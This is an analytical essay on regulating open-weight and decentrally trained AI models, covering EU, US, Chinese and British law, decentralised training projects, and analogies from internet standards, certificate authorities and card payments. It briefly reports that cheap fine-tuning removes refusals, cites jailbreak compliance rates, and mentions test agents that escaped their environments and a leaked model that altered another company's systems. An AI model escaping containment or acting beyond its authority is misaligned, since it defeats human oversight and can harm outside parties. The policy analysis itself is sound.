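
operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose the insurance firm fine-tuned copy B on claims documents totaling a billion tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads. That took 6 × 32 billion × 1 billion, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. The threshold is a third of the original 4 × 10²⁴, or about 1.3 × 10²⁴, so the firm used roughly 1/7,000 of it.

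| Change to the example model | Operations | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Training out refusals with 100 examples of 500 tokens each, repeated ten times | About 10¹⁷ | 14 million times less |
| The insurance firm's fine-tune | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 7,000 times less |
| Further training on 7 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | Just over |

If the firm didn't know how much computing the original model took and couldn't estimate it, the guidelines would set the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations. The firm would still have used only about 1/170 of that amount. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

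In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that the computing-power test misses the modifications that matter most. Gomes cites experiments by Qi and colleagues in which ten hostile examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to undermine a model's safety training. Computing power is a reasonable guide to whether a modification has added a great deal of knowledge to a model, but a poor guide to whether it has removed the safeguards on knowledge the model already had.

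The Commission has some room to respond, because the one-third test is only indicative and removing the refusals from a very advanced model may well change its systemic risk significantly at almost no cost. The guidelines also justify the threshold partly on the grounds that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk. This seems to leave the original provider responsible for foreseeing the effects of smaller ones, including the removal of refusals. If so, a company that publishes the weights of a model with systemic risk would have to do the kind of worst-case test that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

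Lowering the threshold for everyone would have a limited effect, because a modifier who becomes a provider is responsible only for the modification. For a model without systemic risk, that means documenting the changes and the new data, with the same exemption for open-source releases. The insurance firm could meet these requirements without testing whether copy B still refuses dangerous requests.

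The firm could still come under the Act in other ways. If it used copy B to price health insurance, the rules for high-risk systems would apply from 2 December 2027, however little computing the fine-tuning took. If the original developer had clearly excluded the EU from the model's distribution and use, a firm that built the model into a product for the EU market would become the model's provider and take on the developer's duties, even if it had not changed the model.

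### What the Commission can do, and has done

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though it prefers to start with informal talks about compliance.

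A recall could make the developer of an open model stop offering the weights, but it wouldn't affect existing copies. The threat of a fine is more useful because it can influence the developer before release.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about safety, outside testing and monitoring. It sent another set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the recipients included Chinese companies, which matters because many leading open models come from China. A request doesn't imply that a company has broken the law.

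In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments. Virkkunen told ECO that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Those incidents involved closed models being tested. If an open model did the same on someone else's computer, its developer might not know there was anything to report.

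The Commission also has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The unit could examine a handful of important releases closely, but not the thousands of derivatives that follow each one.

### The United States regulates the largest developers and exempts published weights

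The Trump administration has set up a voluntary safety review for the most capable new models. According to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026), the review reportedly leaves out open-weight models from American companies, and the White House had no plans to publish the rules. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) understands the exclusion to cover Chinese open models too. He calls the programme voluntary in name only, because companies that refuse to cooperate may face export controls or other intervention.

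State laws make no such exception. California's SB 53 counts releasing a model's weights as deploying it. The law covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

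Both laws therefore apply to Meta or OpenAI when they publish a large enough model, but they don't cover the example model, which took one twenty-fifth of the computing needed to qualify, or the insurance firm's changes to it.

Export controls can stop a company from giving foreigners access to a model, but so far they have dealt mainly with closed models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the June order against Anthropic required a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models anywhere in the world. It did not cover published weights, and the government withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect.

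*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Washington now has no legal tool for controlling published weights. It also reports that Chinese legal scholars have noticed this, and that they read American law as treating an upload to Hugging Face as publication, which lets Chinese models spread freely. On that reading, an American company could need a licence to let one foreign customer use a model on its servers, but not to publish the model's weights for anyone to download.

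Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. One candidate is the period before a model's weights are published, when a single company holds them and the government knows where to send an order to delay release.

According to Cheung and Wang, discussion in Washington turned in July to banning open-weight models from certain countries, or requiring labels that show where a model was made. Country of origin is a crude substitute for testing. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites a 2025 government evaluation in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaking techniques, compared with 8% for American reference models. That supports concern about DeepSeek, but the difference matters less once someone deliberately retrains a model.

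### China could stop the most important releases

Beijing hasn't stopped Chinese companies from publishing their best weights, but a decision to do so may affect open models more than any other. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones, according to the Manhattan Institute. Qwen alone had more than 150,000 derivatives there. A ban would leave people everywhere with fewer advanced models to modify, although they would keep those they had already downloaded.

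Cheung and Wang see signs that Beijing is moving towards a tiered system. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three levels:

- Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would file details with the regulator and publish freely.
- Strategic or frontier technology would have to pass a security assessment and comply with export controls.
- Core technology affecting national security would normally stay closed, or open only within tight limits.

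Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that developers may not publish, including any whose weights could help someone learn how to make biological or chemical weapons. By late July the state broadcaster was explaining the tiered approach to the public through one of its commentary accounts.

None of this was law in August, but the commerce ministry had already called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Officials at those meetings suggested treating the leak or theft of AI technology as a national-security offence.

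Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, doubts that the Chinese government has decided whether to do so. At a conference in July, China's leader, Xi Jinping, said countries should encourage open source but also called for stronger safeguards against losing control of AI. Webster thinks officials could already stop a release, and infers that they judged the risks of models such as Kimi K3 acceptable. Open releases bring Chinese companies customers and investment, undercut expensive American rivals and help domestic chipmakers tune their products.

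Webster thinks a serious cyberattack or a demonstrated biological danger is more likely to change officials' minds than fear of dissidents, because China already watches its internet closely. Even then, the government might require companies to filter training data instead of keeping the weights private. Officials may also expect American labs to encounter new dangers first, since the leading Chinese open models are thought to be about six months behind. That would give Chinese officials time to stop a release, if the American labs recognise the danger and disclose it.

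### Laws aimed at the person who has the model

Britain has taken a different approach to AI tools designed to create sexual images of children. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, set out an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying one, with up to five years in prison. Having the file would be enough, subject to the usual defences, and prosecutors wouldn't have to show that the developer broke a licence or that the accused had published anything.

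In theory, this approach can reach a private copy like D, but police would still have to find the file, probably on a device they had seized for another reason. The approach also depends on the tool's purpose, so an ordinary image model that someone could misuse isn't covered until somebody adapts it for that use.

The EU has added a wider ban to the AI Act, effective from 2 December 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the ban covers systems that create child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of an identifiable person without consent. Nobody may put a system on the EU market for that purpose, or market any system without reasonable measures to prevent it from producing such material. Businesses and other organisations may not use a system for that purpose either. The Act's definition of a user excludes people acting privately, so national criminal law has to deal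 with them.

A regulator may decide that the requirement for "reasonable" measures means that developers of open image models must remove relevant images from the training data, as well as train the models to refuse. Developers have to guess what is reasonable until a regulator or court decides.

Britain's possession offence would be hard to extend to language models that don't refuse. Most people would see no legitimate purpose in a tool built to produce child abuse images, but a model with its refusals removed might belong to a novelist, a security researcher or someone planning an attack, and the file would look the same in all three cases.

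### Which copies does the law reach?

The developer of copy A is the easiest to regulate, and European law already requires the developer to publish a summary of A's training data. If training A had taken three times as much computing power, the developer would also have to test A and reduce its systemic risks. A regulator could fine the developer for releasing A without doing so.

The insurance firm's fine-tuning is too small to make it a provider, so it is responsible mainly for how it uses B. Besides the rules on high-risk systems, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive may apply to it. According to Gomes, the directive can make firms that deploy modified models liable for harm.

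A government can't fine the uploader of copy C without identifying them, but it could order Hugging Face to remove the page. Neither the Commission nor an American state can do much about copy D. Only a law against possession or harmful use applies to its operator, and it can be enforced only after something leads investigators to the computer.

### Should a government be able to ban an open model?

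MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks banning all open models would be a terrible idea. He wants Congress to require a risk review for every highly capable model, open or closed, and to ban those that fail. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a contractor's mistake during testing and altered another company's systems. In August Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy thinks publishing them should not exempt that version from the same scrutiny.

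MacCarthy accepts the July industry letter's request not to prohibit open weights, but says the wider campaign went too far by helping to exempt open models from the review. A company that opposes a general ban could consistently support compulsory testing, but not MacCarthy's last step, a review that can block a release, because that amounts to a conditional prohibition.

Opponents of such a review say it would be pointless, since users can remove whatever safeguards the reviewers approved. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their outputs. That is true, but the company behind a closed model may notice and close the account. A stronger reply would be that the reviewers should test the model with its refusals removed, so that their verdict still holds after someone removes them.

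Opponents also doubt that anyone could enforce a ban. The AI writer Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, expects that a ban would stop legitimate American users while "bad actors abroad would simply download" the weights. MacCarthy answers that most people get models from sites like Hugging Face or run them on large cloud services, and those companies are subject to American law. He compares a ban to outlawing child abuse material, which governments do even though some people still find it.

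Civitai's ban on models of real people gives MacCarthy's answer some support, since few of the deleted models reappeared on Hugging Face. But a legal ban would be just as weak against determined attackers and would also take the model away from defenders. According to the Manhattan Institute, Hugging Face relied on a Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, to investigate a break-in at its servers. MacCarthy's proposal would bar such a model from the American market only if it failed the review, so a good review would weigh the benefits to defenders as well as the dangers.

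Companies outside American jurisdiction are harder to regulate, and MacCarthy proposes working with China to reach them. He points out that the two governments already cooperate against child abuse networks and online scams, and he would make access to the American market conditional on passing the review. Cheung and Wang report that Chinese scholars are proposing similar security assessments, which gives some grounds for hope, but they also show how much Beijing gains from open releases.

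Gomes objects that restrictions may move the danger somewhere less visible, because people who can't get a model legally may turn to informal copies, foreign cloud services or suppliers beyond Western regulation. The paper's main evidence concerns other products. American investigators broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips, and 69% of organisations in one survey suspected or knew that staff were using forbidden AI tools. These cases show that people evade restrictions, but not that the restrictions made things worse overall.

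Gomes is more persuasive about whom a ban would harm. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the processors that advanced AI needs. For many others, downloading and adapting a model is the only practical way to control one locally. A decision in Washington could take that option away from the Sri Lankan journalists who wrote their own constitution. A ban limited to the few most dangerous models would harm them much less, because they usually can't run the largest ones.

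Instead of restricting access, Gomes proposes building controls into the chips that could confirm what they are running and limit unapproved work. An international body loosely modelled on the nuclear inspectorate would oversee this. Such a system is the only measure discussed here that could, in principle, reach copy D. But it would require governments to agree, manufacturers to redesign their chips and owners to replace the ones they have. Gomes acknowledges the problem of older hardware and the threat to civil liberties, since an oppressive government could use chips that report on their users as easily as a safety inspector could.

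### Who gains from restrictions?

Supporters of open models often say that closed laboratories want restrictions for commercial reasons, and the laboratories do have an obvious motive. Any company with suitable servers can sell access to an open model, and the Manhattan Institute argues that this competition pushes prices down towards the cost of computing. If governments keep open models off the market, the companies that sell closed ones have more customers to gain. Supporters usually direct the accusation at Anthropic because it did not sign the July letter and publishes warnings about its rivals' open models.

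Anthropic can point out that in September 2025 it endorsed SB 53, which applies to its own closed models as well as to other companies' open ones. This counts in its favour, though a large company can usually afford compliance more easily than a small competitor can. NVIDIA, which helped lead the campaign against restrictions, has its own interest in protecting its chip sales. A regulator should expect both sides to argue for what suits them, and should ask for test results it can check.

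The Manhattan Institute proposes a trade based on these interests. The leading American laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate on security threats, including the theft and copying of their models. In exchange, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each passed an independent risk evaluation. Businesses could then plan around American releases, and fewer would depend on Chinese ones.

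This would give MacCarthy independent reviews and give the letter's signatories more open models. It wouldn't bind Chinese companies or any American laboratory that declined the antitrust protection. The Institute expects the range of suitable models to be narrow, because they have to be good enough to compete with Chinese releases but safe enough to publish. A schedule also puts pressure on evaluators, who may hesitate to fail a model that businesses expect next month. Congress would have to let evaluators delay a release without the laboratory losing its protection. Otherwise, the laboratory would have a strong reason to look for a more lenient evaluator.

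## Who sets the rules when no single organisation trains the model?

MacCarthy's review and the Manhattan Institute's trade both depend on a laboratory that can delay a release. Decentralised training, where many owners train one model together, in principle has no such laboratory, though a company has made most of the important decisions in the largest projects so far.

### How separate parties train one model

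Large companies sometimes spread a training run across several of their own data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats this separately from training by a community over the internet, because the company still controls the whole run.

In a typical community run, every participant starts with the same copy of the model. Each trains its copy for a while on its own share of the text, then sends the others a compressed record of how its weights changed. Software decides which changes to accept, averages them and updates everyone's copy:

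new weights = old weights + *a* × (average of the accepted changes)

The number *a* sets the size of the step. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which *a* was 1 for most of training, so each new version was roughly the average of the participants' versions. Participants trained for 20 minutes, exchanged changes for about 70 seconds, and repeated the cycle.

Later stages of training can work this way too. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes INTELLECT-2, a model that the company Prime Intellect trained by having more than 800 computers generate answers to problems. Software scored the answers, and the model learned from the scores. A community could in principle have answers scored on how well they follow its constitution.

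### How large are these models?

The table estimates computing with the formula from the last section (6 × parameters × tokens).

| Model | Organiser | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants |
| Consilience | Nous Research, on its Psyche network | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
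| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI, on the Templar project | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | Anyone who passed admission checks |

Covenant-72B is the largest of these, but 0G Labs (2026) says in a press release that it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025. In the same release, the company said it had only just begun retraining the model in public.

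In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth of the computing behind frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant AI's model was finished later but falls within the range Epoch AI described. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023. Jack Clark wrote in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024, but it might seem a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

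Decentralised runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier training has recently grown about fivefold. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts it will catch up this decade, because volunteers and small companies would have to gather an enormous amount of hardware. Prime Intellect itself trained INTELLECT-3, the successor to INTELLECT-2, centrally. The Decentralization Research Center concluded in October 2026 that frontier-scale training remains concentrated.

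### Who decides in practice?

Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B are the best tests of whether participants set the rules, because both let strangers join.

| Decision | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Covenant AI's team chose web text, then a richer mixture | Pluralis chose FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset |
| Objective | Predict the next token | Predict the next token |
| Whose work counts | Scoring software picks up to 20 participants each round | Pluralis admits computers, and only its own computers do the averaging |
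| Release | Covenant AI published the weights under an Apache licence | Pluralis saves the checkpoints, so it is best placed to decide |
| Rule on values or safety | None in the scoring system | None in the admission checks |

At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B, and on average the contributions of about 17 counted towards each round. Participants supplied computing power, but the team decided how to train the model. It lengthened the training schedule when fewer participants took part than planned, and reduced the step size when progress slowed.

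The team also fine-tuned the model for conversation on 14.8 billion tokens of example dialogues and tasks. This stage affects how a model treats users much more than the first does, and it took place outside the open network. The main results cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions, but include no tests of refusals, honesty or bias.

Pluralis kept even more control over its training run. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 contributed computers, most with consumer graphics cards, took part over 40 days. A single service run by Pluralis controlled which computers could join and assigned each one a part of the model. It also issued credentials that expired, so Pluralis could remove a participant by not renewing theirs. The researchers acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized", though they hope to build a protocol that needs no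 central coordinator.

Covenant AI's project depended on another organisation's network, Bittensor, a blockchain that pays participants in digital tokens. According to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*, the Rao Foundation operates the computers that approve transactions, and only a group called the Triumvirate can upgrade the blockchain. Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves has published a plan to decentralise the protocol fully by about December 2027.

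Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, a month after publishing its report. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Steeves of keeping control over the network. Dare also alleged that Steeves had suspended token payments to Covenant's projects, which Unchained says would have eliminated the team's income. Steeves denied having the power to do that, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. Whoever is right, the team believed that one man could shut off its funding, even though it had trained its 72-billion-parameter model with strangers' computers.

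### Where could a project enforce a standard?

Covenant's scoring software already rejects poor work. It measures how well the model predicts a small sample of text before and after applying a participant's update, and favours updates that improve the predictions. It also checks whether an update improves the model more on other text than on the text assigned to that participant. If so, the participant gets a negative score, because they may have copied somebody else's work. The software then scales each accepted update against the median size, so that one unusually large update can't dominate the average.

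A project could test the model on questions it should refuse and others it should answer, then reject updates that make the results worse. This would work badly early in training, when the model can't yet hold a conversation and has no refusals to measure. A single update may also change the model's behaviour too little to detect, and a backdoor might not affect the results. The method suits fine-tuning better, provided the project keeps some questions secret so participants can't train the model specifically for them.

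Rewards give participants a reason to follow the rules. A network could withhold tokens from anyone whose updates repeatedly weaken refusals, much as Covenant's system withholds them from people who appear to copy. But withholding tokens has little effect on a participant who doesn't need the money or is being paid by someone else to sabotage the model.

A project can also require tests before accepting a checkpoint, a saved version of the model. In the Pluralis run, new contributors normally started from a checkpoint that Pluralis had saved. If the project accepted only checkpoints that passed a refusal test, later contributors would build on a tested version. The same rule could apply to the final release, and that test could include fine-tuning the model to try to remove its refusals.

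These measures can't keep a rejected checkpoint private if every participant already has it. Each participant in the Covenant run held the complete model, so any of them could have published a version that failed a test.

### Splitting the weights

Pluralis divided its model into seven parts and gave each computer only one. Text passed through the parts in order, and corrections passed back in reverse. Contributors could join only the five middle parts, while Pluralis ran the first and last itself.

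Avraham and colleagues say that no single party ever possesses the complete weights. This fairly describes the contributors' situation, but Pluralis ran two of the parts, did the averaging for all of them and saved their checkpoints, so it could presumably have assembled the model. The researchers cite separate work meant to stop anyone from extracting the weights from a participant's computer.

If nobody could assemble the model, people would have to send requests through the network. The network's participants would then have the same controls as the developer of a closed model. This is the only design discussed here in which a community could keep enforcing a behaviour standard after training.

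It would do so by giving up the benefits of open weights, so the Sri Lankan journalists couldn't adapt the model without the network's permission. Contributors would also find it hard to check whether the model meets the standard, since someone who holds one-seventh of a model can't test how the whole model answers. Pluralis presents the design mainly as a way to keep the model's commercial value among the people who trained it, but the design would be just as useful for keeping control of the model.

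### Sentient's fingerprinted models

Sentient, which promotes community-owned AI, wants a model's owners to keep some control even when anyone can download the weights. Its proposed format is called OML, for open, monetisable and loyal. People would run the model themselves, but the owners would receive payment, and the model would work only for uses the owners had approved.

In the first version, the owners train many fingerprints into the model. These are secret phrases of the same kind that can help a host recognise a copy. If a company later sells access to the model without permission, someone can send the company's service a few of the phrases and use the answers as evidence that it is running the community's model. The community could then try to impose a penalty.

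Researchers working with Sentient have tested part of this. In 2025 they reported putting 24,576 fingerprints into an eight-billion-parameter Llama model without making it noticeably less capable, and found that fingerprints could survive ordinary further training. The large number is useful because each check reveals a phrase to the suspected company, which can then block it.

Those results support the claim that owners can recognise their model, but they don't establish loyalty, because a fingerprint doesn't make a model refuse a forbidden request. To collect a penalty, the owners would also need a deposit, an agreement or a legal right to the weights. They also can't send secret phrases to a copy that someone runs offline.

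### Why token voting is a weak way to choose values

A community that owns a model still has to decide what to approve. Many blockchain projects give each token one vote, so a few large holders can outvote everyone else.

In a hypothetical community of 1,000 members, five people each hold 12% of the tokens. The other 995 share the remaining 40%, or about 0.04% each, so each large holder has nearly 300 times as many votes as an ordinary member. The community votes on a rule that would delay a model's release until it passes a test on biological weapons. The five oppose the rule because a delay might lower the price of their tokens, and everyone else supports it.

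| Voting method | Votes of the five | Votes of the 995 | Does the rule pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per token | 60% | 40% | No |
| One vote per person | 0.5% | 99.5% | Yes |
| Votes equal to the square root of tokens held | 8% | 92% | Yes |
| Square root, after the five spread their tokens over about 1,500 accounts | 60% | 40% | No |

The square-root method reduces the advantage of wealth only if the community can tell which accounts belong to the same person. If the five largest holders split their tokens across accounts as small as everyone else's, they have 60% of the votes again. One vote per account would fail in the same way. Requiring a two-thirds majority would stop the five from passing a rule alone, but they could still block anything the other 995 wanted.

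One vote per person therefore requires some check on identity, which is hard to reconcile with a network that anyone can join anonymously. Participants in INTELLECT-1 and Consilience were approved, so the organisers could have run such a vote, but whoever approved the participants would also have chosen the voters. Drawing members by lot for public deliberation also requires an identity check.

### What if some participants leave?

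Participants who lose a vote over a rule can copy the protocol, remove the rule and start again. Pluralis has put its code on GitHub, and Covenant AI's licence lets anyone continue training from its published weights. Neither organisation could easily stop a group that wanted to train without a safety test.

Dissenters who left to train their own model would still need hardware. Covenant AI expected each participant to have at least eight expensive NVIDIA B200 data-centre processors. If five of its 20 participants left, they would have a quarter of the computing power and would have to persuade others to accept a new token, or work without one. That gives dissenters a reason to stay and compromise during a long run, though the reason is weaker for small models. BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026), a press release,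 says the company Chutes reported spending $6,500 on an eight-billion-parameter run.

Dissenters have even less need to split the network once the weights are public, because they can wait for the others to finish the expensive training and then fine-tune the refusals out for a few dollars. In a split-weight project, they would need to copy every part of the model. The contributors to Pluralis-8B couldn't have done that alone, because they never held the first or last part.

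Members can also leave to keep a rule. If large token holders abolished a safety test, the minority could take the published weights and continue under the old standard. The model without the test would remain available, but businesses could choose the version that kept it.

### Whom could a regulator hold responsible?

For now, regulators can usually find a company to hold responsible. Training Covenant-72B took nearly five times the computing power that the European Commission uses as a rough threshold for a general-purpose model. If the AI Act applies to it, its provider must publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy. Covenant AI is the obvious candidate for provider, since it chose the data and published the weights. Training Pluralis-8B took about a quarter of the threshold.

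Neither is close to the threshold for systemic risk, but a much larger volunteer network could reach it. According to Epoch AI's figures, Folding@home, which pooled volunteers' computers for medical research, was fast enough at its peak to carry out about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, twice the threshold. A model trained with that much computation would need safety testing under European law, whoever trained it. California's main duties might not apply even to a model above the state's higher threshold, because they depend on the developer's revenue, and a loose group of volunteers may have none.

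If no company were in charge, a regulator could consider several groups:

- **The programmers** who wrote the protocol may have no control over a run that uses it.
- **The people who lend computers** may live in dozens of countries, and in a split-weight project they can't test the model they are helping to train.
- **Large token holders** may be hard to identify, but they can change the rules and they profit from the result.
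- **Whoever publishes the finished weights** takes a distinct step that a regulator can observe, although that person may be anonymous.

A sensible test would assign responsibility to whoever had the power to stop the release. In the hypothetical community, that would be the five large holders rather than the other 995 members. The test would also discourage a company from calling a project decentralised to avoid responsibility while it still admits participants and saves the checkpoints.

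Epoch AI warns that decentralised training limits any regulation that relies on finding large data centres. If Bittensor carries out its plan for 2027, its network may no longer have a foundation or a small group with special powers over it. A regulator could still order Hugging Face to take down a published model, but it might have no one to order to test the model before release.

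## How do other standards bodies get compliance without a central authority?

Other fields have partly solved the problem of getting organisations to follow rules without a central authority. No single body runs the internet, but computers from rival manufacturers use the same rules to exchange messages. Website certificates, card payments and synthetic DNA also have standards that cover many independent organisations in many countries. How well each standard works depends largely on whether organisations that ignore it lose something they need.

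### Internet protocols

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards, including those for routing data and delivering email. Ten Oever and Moriarty describe it as a loosely organised group with no members, dues or board of directors. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list and comment on a draft. The group's chair judges whether the group has dealt with the serious objections, even if some people still disagree, rather than counting votes. Participants also consider whether the draft works in real systems. The IETF (2004) calls this "rough consensus and running code".

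*IETF Mission Statement* (Alvestrand, 2004) explains that a standard describes how to do something for people who choose to do it, and that the IETF doesn't try to mandate or police its use. Mark Nottingham, who writes about internet standards, gives the stock reply "There are no standards police" to newcomers who expect the organisation to punish violations.

The IETF rarely needs a central authority to enforce its standards. If a company wrote an email program that addressed messages in its own format, other companies' servers couldn't deliver them, and its customers would notice within minutes.

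A standard spreads much more slowly when people can ignore it and still connect. The IETF published the first version of IPv6, a replacement for the internet's addressing system, in 1995 because the old system would run out of addresses. The old system kept working, so network operators could put off the change. Three decades later, only about half of Google's users connect through IPv6.

Compliance is weaker when ignoring a request has no consequences. Websites can publish a file called robots.txt, which asks automated programs not to visit certain pages. The IETF standardized the file's format in 2022, so every such program can read the request. But programs can ignore the request and copy the pages anyway, and some do.

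### Website certificates

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate, a signed file that links the site's address to its encryption key. Companies called certificate authorities issue these files. If a certificate authority gives a stranger a certificate for the bank's address, the stranger may be able to impersonate the bank.

Certificate authorities and browser makers write the rules for issuing certificates together in the CA/Browser Forum. A new rule needs support from two-thirds of the voting authorities and more than half of the voting browser makers. The Forum can't punish anyone, but each major browser maker decides which authorities to trust, and few customers will buy certificates from an authority that a popular browser doesn't trust.

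This power also shapes the rules. In 2019 the certificate authorities voted down a proposal to cut the maximum life of a certificate to about 13 months. Apple then announced that its browser would reject longer-lasting certificates issued from September 2020, so the authorities had to adopt the shorter limit anyway.

Symantec's removal shows how the penalty works against a large company. The firm sold certificates under several brands, including VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust. Google said that as of 2015, Symantec had issued more than 30% of all valid certificates. Silicon Republic's *Google finalises plans to distrust Symantec certificates* traces the dispute to a public post in January 2017 about questionable certificates. *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates* (Böck, 2017) explains that Symantec had issued some certificates for web addresses whose owners hadn't asked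 for them.

Google said its investigation had grown from 127 certificates to at least 30,000, while Symantec said only the 127 were wrongly issued. Google's larger complaint, which gHacks' *Google* quotes, was that Symantec had let other organisations issue certificates "without the appropriate or necessary oversight".

Google's first plan, in March 2017, would have rejected certificates by age, starting with the oldest. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors security threats, the limit would have been 33 months in June, 27 in August and 21 in September. After a long public debate, Google adopted a slower plan.

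| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late July 2017 | Google settles the final plan |
| August 2017 | Symantec agrees to sell its certificate business to DigiCert, a competitor |
| 11 September 2017 | Google announces the plan to the wider public |
| 1 December 2017 | Cut-off for new certificates from Symantec's old system; Chrome 65 later rejects any issued after this date |
| 17 April 2018 | Planned general release of Chrome 66, which rejects Symantec certificates issued before June 2016 |
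| October 2018 | Chrome 70 reaches the public and rejects the rest |

Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) says the timetable was meant to allow a reasonable transition to new, independently run systems. Site owners had to get new certificates during the transition. Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) warned those who hadn't that their sites would stop working in major browsers, including Chrome. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes the removal of trust as the result of a consensus among browser makers, so site owners couldn't avoid it by asking visitors to switch browsers.

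Removing Symantec took 21 months from the first public post. The company probably got some of that time because it was so big that cutting it off at once would have broken a large part of the web, but it still lost its certificate business.

Browser makers used a gentler method against Entrust, another established authority. The Chrome team, quoted in *Chrome’s Entrust Certificate Distrust*, complained of six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced in June 2024 that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates from 12 November. According to DigiCert, which competes with Entrust, Apple's and Mozilla's cut-off dates followed later that month. Certificates that Entrust had already issued kept working until they expired, so fewer sites faced sudden disruption. Entrust sold its public certificate business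 to another competitor in early 2025.

Browser makers have enforced the rules against two large companies without a court or regulator. Their system depends on someone noticing violations and on a handful of unelected companies using their power fairly.

### Card payments

Shops that accept payment cards must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). It has 12 main requirements, such as encrypting card numbers sent over public networks, limiting who can see them and testing security regularly. Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB set up a council in 2006 to maintain the standard, but the card companies enforce it themselves.

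They get compliance through a chain of contracts. Visa requires the banks that handle shops' card payments to make sure the shops comply. The banks write this requirement into their contracts with shops, which must in turn use compliant suppliers. Shops that take more than six million payments a year on one company's cards generally need a formal assessment every year. Most small shops assess themselves with a questionnaire.

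Penalties pass down the same chain. After hackers broke into the systems of Genesco, an American shoe retailer, in 2010, Visa charged the two banks that handled its payments about $13.3 million. Most of this was compensation for fraud and other costs at the banks that had issued the cards. Genesco didn't need an agreement with Visa to be liable, because its contracts with its own banks let them recover the money from it. Genesco sued Visa over the charges in 2013. A shop that refuses to comply can also lose the ability to take cards, which few can afford.

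Even so, many companies don't maintain their security between assessments. Verizon's *Payment Security Report* for 2020 found that 27.9% of the organisations it examined fully complied in 2019, down from 55.4% in 2016. Verizon sells security services, and its sample wasn't representative of all shops, but the decline suggests that passing an annual assessment is easier than complying all year.

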